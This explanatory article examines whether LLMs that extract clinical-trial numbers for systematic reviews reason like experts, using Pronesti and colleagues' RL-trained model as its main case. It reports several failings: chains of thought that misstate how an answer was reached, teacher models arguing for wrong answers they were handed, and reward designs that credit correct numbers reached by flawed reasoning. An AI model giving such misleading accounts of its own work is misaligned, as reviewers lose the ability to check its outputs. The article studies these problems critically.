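# Expert-like reasoning in models that extract clinical evidence: can it be inspected and trusted?

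## How do reviewers and models extract evidence from a clinical trial?

Evidence extraction is the step in a systematic review where reviewers find the data they need in a study report and record them. In a systematic review, reviewers gather all the studies on a defined medical question, appraise them and, where it makes sense, combine their results. Doctors and guideline panels use the combined result to choose between treatments. Extraction is slow, and since about 2023 researchers have tried to use large language models for it. These are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can extract the numbers from a trial paper.

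Some of these models first write out steps like those a trained human reviewer takes: find the percentage in a table, look up how many people it refers to, and multiply the two. Expert alignment is agreement between a model's written steps and a trained reviewer's, and is unrelated to alignment with human values. Developers of these models present it as a reason to trust them. Pronesti, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Study-Level Inference from Clinical Trial Papers via Reinforcement Learning-Based Numeric Reasoning*, trained a small model to work this way and wrote that aligning machine reasoning with expert workflows ensures "interpretability and trustworthiness". That claim is hard to judge without knowing what steps the reviewer takes.

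### From one trial to a treatment decision

In a randomised controlled trial, participants are randomly assigned to treatments, and each group is called an arm. Christopher Hawkey led one such trial of stem cell transplants for adults whose Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, had not responded to other treatment. The transplants used the patients' own blood-forming cells. There were 23 patients in the transplant arm and 22 in a control arm, where doctors delayed the transplant for a year (HealthDay, 2015).

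An outcome is whatever the researchers measure to see what the treatment did. Remission is a binary outcome, because each patient either reaches it or does not. For a binary outcome, a reviewer needs the event count (how many people had the outcome) and the participant total (how many people the result includes) in each arm, which makes four numbers. A continuous outcome is a quantity, such as blood pressure. For this, the reviewer needs the mean, the standard deviation (how widely individual results spread) and the participant total in each arm, which makes six.

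A systematic review of stem cells for Crohn's disease used Hawkey's trial and two others for the outcome "clinical remission". Its authors put the results in a forest plot, a chart with one row per study. Pronesti and colleagues reproduce the plot, and these are its numbers:

| Trial | Remission, stem cells | Remission, placebo or control | Weight | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
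| Hawkey 2015 | 8 of 23 | 2 of 22 | 23.9% | 3.83 (0.91 to 16.07) |
| Melmed 2015 | 4 of 28 | 0 of 16 | 7.9% | 5.28 (0.30 to 92.10) |
| Panes 2016 | 57 of 107 | 43 of 105 | 68.2% | 1.30 (0.97 to 1.74) |
| All three | 69 of 158 | 45 of 143 | 100% | 1.88 (0.80 to 4.41) |

A square on the chart marks each trial's estimate, and trials that carry more weight get bigger squares. A horizontal line through the square shows the confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data. A vertical line marks no effect, and a diamond at the bottom shows the pooled result.

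Every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no difference. A panel reading this plot would see estimates that tend to favour stem cells but too few patients to be sure, and would have to weigh this against the harms. Medical News Today reported 76 serious adverse events among Hawkey's transplant patients, against 38 among the controls, and one transplant patient died. Hawkey thought doctors could not recommend the treatment for widespread use, though it might be a risk worth taking for a few patients who had run out of options. The pooled estimate of benefit was calculated from twelve whole numbers that somebody copied out of three papers.

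### What the reviewer does

The standard manual for this work is the Cochrane Handbook, published by an international network that also publishes thousands of reviews. In its chapter on extraction, *Collecting data*, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) tell reviewers to decide what they are looking for before they open the paper. "Remission" alone is too vague. The reviewer should specify the general domain, the measuring instrument, the metric (for example, a final value or a change since the start of the trial), the way of summarising the group, and the timing. Trial papers often contain several results for what sounds like one outcome, and the answer can change a lot depending on which result the reviewer chooses.

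Hawkey's trial has at least three results that a hurried reader could record as remission. HealthDay led with the finding that the transplant was not associated with *sustained* remission at one year. The review instead counted patients who scored below 150 on the Crohn's Disease Activity Index (CDAI) over the last three months, and found 8 in the transplant group and 2 in the control group. Assessors also judged 8 transplant patients and 2 controls to be free of active disease on endoscopy and radiology. A reviewer who used the endoscopy row by mistake would therefore record the right numbers, and checking the numbers alone would not reveal the error.

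The comparison needs the same care. In their worked example, Pronesti and colleagues call Hawkey's control arm "placebo", but those patients knew they would receive a transplant later. The review's column heading, "Placebo or control", covers both cases.

Reviewers next find the numbers, which are usually in a table. *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models* (Yun, Pogrebitskiy and colleagues, 2024) annotated 699 results from 120 trials and found 471 of them in tables. The rest can be in running text or only in a graph. When a number is only in a graph, reviewers write to the investigators or measure the graph with software. The Handbook also recommends recording where each item came from, which a model's written steps are supposed to show too. The form should also have boxes for "not reported" and "cannot tell", so that nobody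 has to guess what a blank means.

The participant total also causes a good deal of trouble, because a paper may give the number of people randomised to an arm, the number who finished the trial and the number measured for a particular outcome. In the Handbook chapter *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) prefer the number observed for the outcome, since using it avoids assumptions about people who weren't observed. If three of Hawkey's 23 transplant patients had dropped out before the assessment, 8 remissions would mean 40% of those observed and 35% of those randomised.

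Many papers do not report numbers in the form the review needs. Some give only percentages, as a trial of the drug belimumab does for serious adverse events, and the reviewer has to multiply by the number of participants to recover the count. In a small arm, this gives an exact answer. For example, 8 is the only count out of 23 that rounds to 34.8%. But in an arm of 400, a reported "16%" could mean 63, 64 or 65 people.

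For continuous outcomes the usual gap is the standard deviation. Authors often print the standard error instead, which measures how precisely the trial has pinned down an arm's mean and shrinks as the arm grows. The conversion is short:

standard deviation = standard error × √(participant total)

This calculation works only with the standard error of a single arm's mean. A reviewer who uses the standard error of the *difference* between arms gets a meaningless result. Authors sometimes mislabel one as the other, so when a figure looks odd, Higgins and colleagues recommend comparing it with those from other studies.

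Last, a second person repeats the extraction without seeing the first person's answers. Cochrane requires this for outcome data. The two then compare forms, and most disagreements come from a simple mistake by one of them. The work is done twice because peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely catch extraction errors later. Cochrane also requires a check that each effect in the review has the same direction and about the same size as in the original paper.

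### From four numbers to a row

After that the work is mechanical. For a binary outcome, let *a* be the event count and *n₁* the participant total in the treatment arm, and let *c* and *n₂* be the same for the control arm. The risk ratio (RR) is the risk in one arm divided by the risk in the other:

RR = (a / n₁) ÷ (c / n₂)

The confidence interval takes a detour through logarithms, because ratios are lopsided. A halving (0.5) and a doubling (2) are opposites, yet their plain average is 1.25. Their logarithms average to zero, as they should. So the reviewer's software computes a standard error on the log scale, goes 1.96 standard errors either way to cover 95%, and converts back:

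SE = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₂)

95% confidence interval = exp(ln RR ± 1.96 × SE)

In Hawkey's trial, the remission rates were 8/23 (0.348) and 2/22 (0.091), which gives a risk ratio of 3.83. The logarithm of 3.83 is 1.342, and its standard error is √(0.125 − 0.043 + 0.5 − 0.045), or 0.732. The interval therefore runs from −0.093 to 2.777 on the log scale, which converts to 0.91 to 16.07, as in the table. Most of its width comes from the 0.5 under the square root, which is large because only two control patients were in remission. With one more control patient in remission, the risk ratio would be 2.55.

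A ratio above 1 means more events with the treatment, which is bad if the events are deaths or adverse events but can be good for other events.

For a continuous outcome the effect is usually the mean difference (MD), the treatment mean minus the control mean. With standard deviations *s₁* and *s₂*:

MD = mean₁ − mean₂

95% confidence interval = MD ± 1.96 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Pronesti and colleagues illustrate it with Dicker 1992, a trial of a hormone treatment in women with endometriosis. The outcome was the number of eggs per woman. The 48 women in the treatment arm averaged 5.22 eggs (standard deviation 2.22), and the 51 controls averaged 3.08 (1.81). The difference is 2.14 eggs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 2.94.

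The same row shows the effect of confusing standard errors with standard deviations, which Higgins and colleagues call "particularly misleading". The standard errors of those two means are 0.32 and 0.25. A reviewer who entered them as standard deviations would get an interval from 2.03 to 2.25, seven times too narrow. The estimate would still be 2.14, so it would look fine. But meta-analysts give more weight to more precise trials, so this trial would far outweigh the others.

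### How often people get it wrong

The limited evidence available suggests that reviewers often make errors when they extract data. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, searched the literature up to December 2016 and had only six studies to analyse. The Handbook chapter by Li and colleagues cites two counts of these errors. In 2005, Jones and colleagues found extraction errors in 20 of 34 reviews. Two years later, Gøtzsche and colleagues found substantial errors in at least 7 of 27 reviews that had computed standardised mean differences, a version of the mean difference for trials that use different scales.

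A second person reduces errors but does not eliminate them. The same chapter cites a 2006 comparison in which two independent extractors made fewer errors than one extractor whose work a colleague checked. In a more recent test, cross-checking cut the error rate per study from 60–65% to 40–45%.

These figures sound worse than they are because they count a whole review or a whole study as wrong if anything in it is wrong. If reviewers extracted 100 numbers for each review and got each number right 99% of the time, about 63% of the reviews would still contain an error. Scores for models usually refer to a single result with four or six numbers, so a 40% error rate for people and a 40% error rate for a model can describe very different levels of skill. A fair comparison would test both on the same papers under the same scoring rule, which is one use of the trials that pair people with models.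 Still, human extraction is clearly some way short of perfect, and some of these errors are also in the published reviews that usually serve as the answer key for testing models.

### What models get right

The first systems for automating extraction predate chatbots. They searched for hand-written patterns, such as a number followed by "patients", and failed whenever a paper used different wording. Researchers then trained classifiers, mostly on labelled abstracts. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) cites a literature review in which 84% of extraction methods focused on abstracts and only 25% were tried on full papers.

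Yun and colleagues ran the first broad test of how well general language models extract the numbers from trials. They gave seven models the abstract and results section of each trial, named the comparison and outcome, and asked for the four or six numbers. GPT-4, the best of them, got every number right for 65.5% of binary outcomes and 48.7% of continuous ones. It made the kinds of mistakes that trainee reviewers make. It took figures from the wrong arm, outcome or time point, picked the wrong participant total when a paper had several, and occasionally confused standard errors with standard deviations. The models also made a more unusual mistake. They tended to answer "unknown" when the right value was negative, possibly because some papers print a minus sign as two hyphens.

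The errors also tend to occur together. GPT-4 got each of the four binary numbers right between 74% and 84% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would get all four right in about 39% of cases, well below the 65.5% that Yun and colleagues measured. One would expect this pattern from a model that goes to the wrong place in the paper and copies everything from there, so being able to trace the numbers to their source seems useful.

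Reported scores depend heavily on how correct answers are counted, though. When Pronesti and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-4 on the 413 records in Yun's dataset that have complete numbers, it got every value right in only 34.5% of them. Yun's score was probably higher partly because it appears to count an answer as correct when the model and the annotators both mark a value as unknown.

Pronesti and colleagues then tested models on full papers. Their main test set has 725 results from 48 Cochrane reviews, and the input for each averages nearly 12,000 tokens (word fragments). Their small model got all the numbers right for 42.2% of results, and Llama 3.1 405B, a general model nearly 58 times its size, did so for 44.3%. On the coarser question of whether the trial favours the treatment, favours the control or is inconclusive, the two scored 81.6% and 82.4%. These scores can be much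 higher because many wrong numbers leave the confidence interval on the same side of the no-effect line.

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak instead had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 fill in a long form for each of 58 trials in hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. For statistical results, 81% to 95% of what the models extracted was correct, depending on the model and the prompt, but they found only 21% to 76% of what they should have found. Gemini did best, at 95% and 76%, when the prompt named the outcomes each meta-analysis needed. Across all kinds of data, 88% of the errors were omissions and 10% were wrong values, such as a control group of 32 people where the paper had 17.

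Those omissions can be harder to inspect than wrong numbers, because the model may show no reasoning steps for a number it leaves out. Pronesti and colleagues concede that their model does not flag missing data, so it has no equivalent of the "not reported" box on a human reviewer's form.

Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, still made errors. A system built on OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, got about three quarters of all items right on five new trials of therapy for insomnia. These scores are all from models of 2024 and early 2025, and general models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are better read as a lower bound than as an estimate of what a system could do in late 2026.

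### Three questions to ask of written steps

A chain of thought is the series of steps a language model writes before or alongside its answer. Pronesti and colleagues ask for one with the instruction "Think about it step by step". Their training data include a sample chain of thought for the Hawkey trial, roughly as follows: remission is a yes-or-no outcome, so the outcome type is binary; the numbers are in Table 2, "Final Assessments", under "CDAI <150 last 3 mo"; 8 of 23 stem cell patients and 2 of 22 controls were in remission.

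A chain of thought can be good in several ways. One is traceability, which means that it lets a reader find the source of a number in the paper. A reader can trace "Table 2, CDAI below 150 for the last three months" but not "the results show 8 remissions". Anyone with the paper can check whether a chain of thought is traceable.

A chain of thought is plausible if it looks sound to a reader. For example, "Remission is yes-or-no, and 8 of the 23 transplant patients reached it" is plausible, and would be even if the model had mistakenly taken the 8 from the endoscopy row.

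A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. If a model writes "I took 8 from Table 2" but recalled the number from a memorised row of the published review, its chain of thought is unfaithful. Rereading the chain of thought or the paper cannot reveal this, so someone has to experiment on the model, for instance by changing the 8 in Table 2 to a 5 and checking whether the answer changes.

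For example, Pronesti and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B write the Hawkey sample by giving it the correct numbers and asking it to explain how to extract them. The explanation is traceable and plausible, but its numbers came from the prompt.

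## How is a model trained to reason like a reviewer?

Pronesti and colleagues trained two versions of the same small model. One learned from explanations like the Hawkey sample. The other wrote its own attempts at reading trial papers, and training favoured the attempts with more correct numbers. This second version was clearly more accurate. Knowing what each kind of training rewards therefore helps in judging whether these models reason like experts.

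### The model and the formula

The small model is Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Its input is the full text of a trial's papers, a comparison such as "Stem cells versus Control", and an outcome such as "Clinical remission". It writes a thought, then a short block of labelled fields with the outcome type and the four or six numbers.

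Ordinary code, not the model, then calculates the risk ratio or mean difference and its 95% confidence interval. The code classifies the trial as supporting the treatment if the whole interval is above the value for no effect, as favouring the control if the whole interval is below it, and as inconclusive otherwise. Hawkey's interval includes 1, so his trial is inconclusive.

This split makes half of the system easy to inspect, because a reader can calculate the conclusion from the four numbers and check the rule for faults. As published, the rule treats any risk ratio above 1 as favoring the treatment, which is right for remission but wrong for deaths. The formula also fails when an arm has no events, as in Melmed's control group, because it then divides by zero. Adding half a patient to both the events and the non-events in each arm reproduces the review's figures for that trial. Pronesti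 and colleagues don't mention this standard correction or an exception for harmful outcomes, though their code may well include both. A reader can spot these bugs and a programmer can fix them, but it is much harder to find out why the model picked 8 rather than another number.

The prompt contains a few of a reviewer's rules. The model should use results from after the treatment rather than before it. If a paper has several time points, it should use the one closest to "the timepoint of interest", or else the latest. But the Hawkey example doesn't specify a time point, and its outcome is just "Clinical remission", the kind of vague description that the Cochrane Handbook warns against. So the model has to guess which of the trial's remission results the review used.

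An earlier system from the same group chose a conclusion without extracting the numbers. In *Query-driven Document-level Scientific Evidence Extraction from Biomedical Studies*, Pronesti, Bettencourt-Silva and colleagues (2025) retrieved about ten passages spread evenly over a trial's papers and grouped the similar ones. A language model then extracted whatever was relevant from each group and used it to choose the conclusion.

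Pronesti and colleagues later tested how much such a system could gain from better retrieval, using 30 trial results and four language models. Even when every passage was relevant, the best F1 score was 68%. (F1 combines how often a predicted label is right with how many of the true cases the model finds.) They concluded that the system should work from numbers, as reviewers do. The switch to numbers did work, but this test doesn't quite establish that conclusion, because ten relevant passages can still leave out a number the model needs.

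### Where the examples come from

The training data come from Cochrane's forest plots. Pronesti and colleagues took reviews with freely available trial papers and machine-readable plots, and matched each row of a plot to the full text of the trial. This gave them 2,072 examples from 104 reviews. They used 1,864 for training and kept 208 to check progress.

Nobody had to label these examples by hand, which saves a lot of work. However, the model is also trained to reproduce any extraction errors in the published reviews. Some of the answers may not be in the trial paper at all, since reviewers sometimes get missing numbers by writing to the investigators.

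The main test set, CochraneForest, has 725 results. It is a somewhat unusual sample of medicine, because the group built it to study conflicting evidence and required each forest plot to contain at least two trials with different conclusions. They dropped that requirement for the training data. They also removed every CochraneForest study from the training data, so that the model couldn't score well by having memorized the answers.

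The other test set is the 413 complete records from Yun and colleagues. These inputs contain only abstracts and results sections, so they are much shorter, averaging about 4,400 tokens. Yun's annotators took the numbers directly from the papers and left a field blank if they couldn't find the number. This set is a useful check because a model that had only learned the habits of Cochrane reviewers should do worse on it.

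### Copying explanations of known answers

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example inputs and the outputs wanted for them. The model reads the paper and the question, and training raises the probability it gives to each token of the wanted output in turn. In symbols, training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(next token | paper, question, earlier tokens)

Training gives every token of the output equal weight. The target output for Hawkey's trial has about 80 words of reasoning and only four numbers that matter, so much of the training goes into the wording of the explanation. A model could get quite good at reproducing that wording by learning how such explanations usually sound.

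Forest plots don't come with explanations, so Llama 3.1 405B wrote one for each in the same way as the Hawkey sample, with the correct numbers in its prompt. The researchers instructed it to explain how to infer the outcome type, which numbers to extract and why, and where they appear. The expert-like order of the steps therefore came from these instructions, and no human reviewer wrote any of the steps. The explanations also justify answers the model already had, whereas a reviewer has to find the answers.

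The researchers had a decent practical reason for showing Llama the answers. On CochraneForest, the same model gets every number right for only 44.3% of results when it has to find the numbers itself. If the training trials are about as hard, then without the answers, more than half of its explanations would have led to at least one wrong number. Keeping only the successful attempts would have left a smaller dataset skewed towards easy trials.

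However, when a review's number isn't in the paper, Llama is still prompted to point to it, and the easiest way to comply is to make something up. Pronesti and colleagues describe no check on the explanations. Checking only the numbers wouldn't catch invented explanations, because the numbers are correct by construction.

*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes a simple test for this kind of justification. The researchers gave a teacher model a wrong answer as though it were right, and the model argued for it about 59% of the time, four to five times as often as a teacher that saw no answer. In one case the right option was C, but the researchers supplied A, and the model explained why A was correct. One could run the same test on Llama by changing the 8 in the Hawkey prompt to a 5 and checking whether the model claims to find the 5 in a table. Pronesti and colleagues don't report such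 a test.

Explanations written to reach a known answer can also harm the model that learns from them. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve 935 maths problems in two ways. In one, the prompt included the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. In the other, the model saw only the problem. They kept only solutions with correct final answers and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. On a benchmark of 500 competition problems, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, while the other scored 78.9%. The gap was 27 points on olympiad problems.

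The solutions written with the answer visible tended to state it near the beginning, and the copy of the model trained on them did the same even though it was no longer shown answers. Most of the loss came from the instruction to reason towards the answer. When Lee and colleagues still showed the model the answer but told it to derive the answer first, the loss fell from 16.2 points to 4.3.

It is unclear how much of this applies to clinical trials. Llama was prompted to explain a given output, which looks like the harmful version. But finding a number in a table takes much less derivation than solving an olympiad problem, and Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and science. Their model also had more room to get worse, since it scored 95.2% before any fine-tuning, whereas the untrained Qwen2.5-7B got all the numbers right for only 14.9% of CochraneForest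 results.

Fine-tuning on Llama's explanations helped that model. It reached the right conclusion for 74.5% of results, up from 69.7%, and did better than a version trained on the answers alone. So the explanations probably didn't do the kind of serious harm that Lee and colleagues describe. But explanations written without seeing the answer might have helped more, and Pronesti and colleagues didn't train a model on those. Seeing the answer seems most likely to make explanations less useful for training where the reviewer has to calculate something, such as a count from a percentage.

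### Rewarding correct numbers

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several attempts without an example output to copy, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Pronesti and colleagues describe this as an alternative to fine-tuning, so the RL model apparently started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and was not trained on Llama's explanations.

They used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An attempt's score means little without knowing how hard the question was. An older method trains another large model to predict how well an attempt should do. GRPO instead compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question, 16 of them in this case:

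advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose there are only four attempts, with scores of 1.00, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.52. The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is about 0.20, so the advantages are roughly +1.0, +0.2, +0.2 and −1.4. Training then makes the first three attempts more likely and the last less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from where it started.

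Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the words of the thought get credit for the numbers that follow, even if those words did not affect the numbers.

The score itself has three parts:

score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.1 × answer format + 0.1 × thought format

The answer format is worth 1 if the block has the required fields, and the thought format is worth 1 if the attempt contains a thought between the right markers. Correctness gives partial credit:

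correctness = (1 + numbers right) / (1 + numbers needed)

The extra 1 is for the outcome type. If the model gets the type wrong or writes an unreadable block, correctness is 0. Whole numbers must match exactly, and decimals must be within 0.001.

If the model reads Hawkey's trial and answers 8 of 23 for the transplant arm and 3 of 22 for the controls, it has three of the four numbers right. Correctness is then (1 + 3) / (1 + 4) = 0.8, and the total score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.84. The model would also score 0.84 if it wrote 20 control remissions instead of 3, although the risk ratio would then be 0.38 instead of 2.55. A model that mistook both standard errors for standard deviations in the Dicker trial would have four of six numbers right and score 0.77, even though its interval would be seven times too narrow.

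The reward has no term for reasoning like an expert, so the content of the model's thought doesn't affect its score. A model that writes an irrelevant thought and then gives the correct numbers (8, 23, 2 and 22) gets a perfect 1.0, while one that names the right table and row, explains its choice well and then gets one number wrong gets 0.84.

Even the small reward for including a thought soon stops affecting training. Pronesti and colleagues found that both format scores rose quickly and levelled off, and they note that the untrained model could already produce the thought format. Once all 16 attempts contain a thought, each gets the same 0.1, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Once the answer-format score is also the same for every attempt, only differences in correctness affect training, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels their 0.8 weight.

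Rewarding only the numbers can plausibly improve the thought too, to the extent that the thought influences the numbers. The model writes the thought first, and a thought that locates the right table should lead to the right numbers more often than one that doesn't. Over thousands of attempts, useful thoughts would then become more common without anyone grading them. Annotators judged the RL model's reasoning sound more often than the fine-tuned model's, which fits this account. But if the model can pick out the 8 and the 23 without using its thought, the reward does little to improve the thought.

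The group has since acknowledged, in *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026), that rewarding the outcome can favour correct answers reached through flawed logic. One remedy, tested in *PRIME* (2026) on maths and engineering problems, is to credit an attempt only if its answer is right and a separate model judges the reasoning sound and consistent with the answer. Training this way gave better accuracy than training on the answer alone. For medical reviews, *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) uses rewards for individual steps that rules can check.

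### Partial credit or all or nothing

A forest plot row with one wrong number is wrong, but the model reached the right conclusion slightly more often when it was trained with partial credit. Pronesti and colleagues also trained a version that got credit only when every number was right. That version reached the right conclusion for 79.7% of CochraneForest results, compared with 81.6% for the version trained with partial credit.

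The likely reason is that GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If all 16 attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that trial. Suppose the model has a probability *q* of getting a trial entirely right, and its attempts are independent. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the chance of 16 identical scores is

q¹⁶ + (1 − q)¹⁶

For a hard trial with *q* = 2%, this comes to 72%, so the model would usually learn nothing from it. With partial credit, it can still learn that two correct numbers are better than one. *SEVA* (2026), a paper on models that check facts against sources, makes the same argument about any output with several required parts.

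When the model does succeed on a hard trial, it will often succeed in only one of 16 attempts. The formula in *G3PO* (Pronesti and colleagues) would then give that success an advantage of 15/√16, or 3.75, which is very large. If the success was a lucky guess, training would strongly reinforce the guess and whatever thought came before it.

But the measured benefit of partial credit is small. The gap of 1.9 points is about 14 results out of 725, and the researchers report only one figure for each version, so some of it could be chance. It's perhaps more surprising that the all-or-nothing version did so well.

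### How accurate the models became

Pronesti and colleagues compared the trained models with larger ones that had no special training for the task. These are the percentages of results for which each model led to the right conclusion, and for which it got every number right:

| Model | CochraneForest: conclusion | CochraneForest: all numbers | Yun's trials: conclusion | Yun's trials: all numbers |
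|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 69.7 | 14.9 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 74.5 | 28.4 | 71.5 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 81.6 | 42.2 | 79.3 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.2 | 27.4 | 69.8 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.2 | 42.5 | 75.3 | 35.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 82.4 | 44.3 | 70.3 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 71.4 | 28.4 | 71.2 | 34.5 |

On CochraneForest, the RL model is practically level with Llama 3.1 405B, with a difference of 0.8 points, or about six results. On Yun's trials it leads Llama by 9 points, which is the comparison given in the paper's abstract. But another untrained model, Qwen2.5-72B, scores higher than Llama on those trials. The RL model leads Qwen by 4 points, or about 17 results out of 413, despite being a tenth of its size.

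RL also improved the small model by 16 points on Yun's trials and by 12 on CochraneForest. Yun's trials come from a different source and have much shorter inputs, so the model seems to have learned something about reading trials in general, not just the habits of Cochrane reviewers.

The fine-tuned model did much worse. On CochraneForest, it scored slightly below the untrained Qwen2.5-14B on conclusions. This doesn't prove that copying explanations is a bad way to learn, because the two training methods differ in other ways, such as the 16 attempts per question. But training on expert-like steps can't explain the best model's accuracy, since it apparently had no such steps to learn from.

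The RL model's largest lead is over retrieval. The best retrieval method, from the group's earlier work, used the same Qwen2.5-7B and reached the right conclusion for 60.2% of CochraneForest results, 21 points below the RL model. The untrained model closed almost half of that gap, scoring 69.7% just by reading the whole paper, extracting numbers and leaving the conclusion to the formula. When Pronesti and colleagues gave the RL model only the ten retrieved passages instead of the whole paper, it scored 59.2%, no better than the retrieval system.

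### Tables, text or both

The researchers also tested which parts of the paper the RL model needs. With only the tables, it reached the right conclusion for 73.1% of CochraneForest results, compared with 65.8% with only the running text and 81.6% with both. The fine-tuned model showed the same pattern, at 70.4%, 62.3% and 74.5%.

Tables matter more, probably because most of the numbers are in them. But a table may have only percentages, or a column heading that makes no sense without the methods section. The researchers may explain in the text which patients they counted and when they measured them. Adding the text to the tables gains 8.5 points, or about 62 results, which is far too many to be due to chance.

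Pronesti and colleagues conclude that accurate reasoning needs both text and tables. That is true across the whole test set, but it doesn't show how often the model has to combine them for a single result. If some trials reported all their numbers in tables and others reported all of theirs in the text, a model would do better with both inputs without ever combining them. One could test for this by counting the results that the model gets right with the full paper but wrong with the text alone and with the tables alone. Some results clearly require combining numbers. In the belimumab trial, for example, the model had to apply percentages from a table to the participant totals.

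The general models in these comparisons are now old, and the group no longer relies on the small model for extraction. *AutoForest* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that produces whole forest plots from trial papers. For the extraction, the group simply prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model that Anthropic released in 2025. They kept the same division of labour, in which the model extracts the numbers and explains where it found them, and a standard statistics package does the rest.

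## Can a reader trace a number through the written reasoning?

A reader can trace some numbers this way. When Pronesti and colleagues annotated the output of their two trained models, the better one gave sound reasoning with a findable source for about a third of its numbers. In the one example they print in full, the chain of thought points to the right table but omits the step where something went wrong.

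### Seventeen or eighteen

Belimumab is a drug for lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. The example is one row of a forest plot, probably from *Belimumab for systemic lupus erythematosus* (2021), the Cochrane review of the drug's benefits and harms. The question is how many participants had at least one serious adverse event on 10 mg/kg of belimumab and how many did on placebo.

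Pronesti and colleagues chose this as a hard example because the trial paper gives only percentages. They say even their human annotators struggled at first to find the right numbers.

The RL model's chain of thought has three steps. The model first classifies the outcome as binary because the outcome is a count of people. It then writes that it will look for the relevant data. Finally, it cites Table 3, where 16.2% of belimumab patients and 19.5% of placebo patients had a serious adverse event. The chain of thought ends there, and the model answers 17 of 111 for belimumab and 22 of 113 for placebo.

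None of those four numbers appears in the chain of thought. A reader who wants to get from the percentages to the counts has to supply the rest:

16.2% × 111 = 17.98, so 18 people

19.5% × 113 = 22.04, so 22 people

The placebo count is right, but the belimumab count should be 18. Seventeen out of 111 is 15.3%, not 16.2%. Seventeen people would be 16.2% of an arm of 105, but the model gives the arm size as 111.

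Pronesti and colleagues nevertheless say the model inferred the counts correctly. The count of 17 may match their answer key, if the reviewers had a slightly different count from the investigators or made an arithmetic slip of their own. But it would still contradict the percentage the model cites as its evidence.

A plausible explanation is that the model dropped the decimals instead of rounding, which would turn 17.98 into 17 and 22.04 into 22, the numbers it printed. A reader can't confirm this from the chain of thought, because it contains no multiplication. Pronesti and colleagues write that the model used the participant totals it had "previously extracted", but the totals aren't in the chain of thought either. In the answer block, each arm's event count comes before its total, and language models write from left to right, so the model wrote 17 before it had written 111 anywhere. If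 it multiplied, it did so internally, where a reader can't see the calculation.

The chain of thought was still useful because it named the table and quoted the two percentages, which spared the reader from searching the whole paper for a count that isn't there. A reader who also has the totals can find the discrepancy with a calculator in a few seconds, but has to know that a multiplication is missing and then do it. A busy reader who sees "Table 3" and two precise percentages may well assume that the counts follow from them.

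### The wrong outcome and the right conclusion

The fine-tuned model did much worse on the same question. Its chain of thought is about deaths, although the question was about serious adverse events. It lists one death among 111 belimumab patients and none among 113 placebo patients, with no explanation except that these numbers are "found in the text". The model then outputs 10 events for belimumab and 5 for placebo.

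This chain of thought lacks coherence because the final answer doesn't follow from the model's stated steps. The steps imply 1 and 0, but the model answered 10 and 5. The RL model has a milder version of the same problem, since its steps imply 18 and it gave a different answer.

The fine-tuned model's mistakes are easier to spot, though. A reader can find them without the trial paper. Comparing the chain of thought with the question shows that deaths are the wrong outcome, and comparing it with the answer shows that the numbers don't match (1 and 0 versus 10 and 5). The RL model's chain of thought looks tidy, and a reader has to do some arithmetic to find an error.

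Putting each set of counts through the risk ratio formula gives these results:

| Source of the counts | Belimumab | Placebo | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages in the trial's table | 18 of 111 | 22 of 113 | 0.83 (0.47 to 1.47) |
| RL model | 17 of 111 | 22 of 113 | 0.79 (0.44 to 1.40) |
| Fine-tuned model | 10 of 111 | 5 of 113 | 2.04 (0.72 to 5.77) |

All three intervals include 1, so all three lead to the conclusion "inconclusive". The fine-tuned model would get full marks for its conclusion even though it reasoned about the wrong outcome, printed two event counts that don't match its reasoning, and estimated twice the risk on belimumab instead of slightly less. A score based on conclusions doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning behind them, so somebody has to read the reasoning.

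### What the annotators found

Pronesti and colleagues did this for 30 trials drawn at random from CochraneForest. Annotators first marked where in each paper the correct numbers came from. The team then read what both models had written and gave each piece of reasoning one of seven labels:

| Label | What it means | RL model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning with traceability | The reasoning supports the number and gives enough clues to find it in the paper | 42 (31.8%) | 34 (25.8%) |
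| Correct reasoning without traceability | The reasoning supports the number, but a reader can't find the source from it | 39 (29.5%) | 24 (18.2%) |
| Correct reasoning, incorrect number | The reasoning is sensible, but the number is wrong | 37 (28.0%) | 41 (31.1%) |
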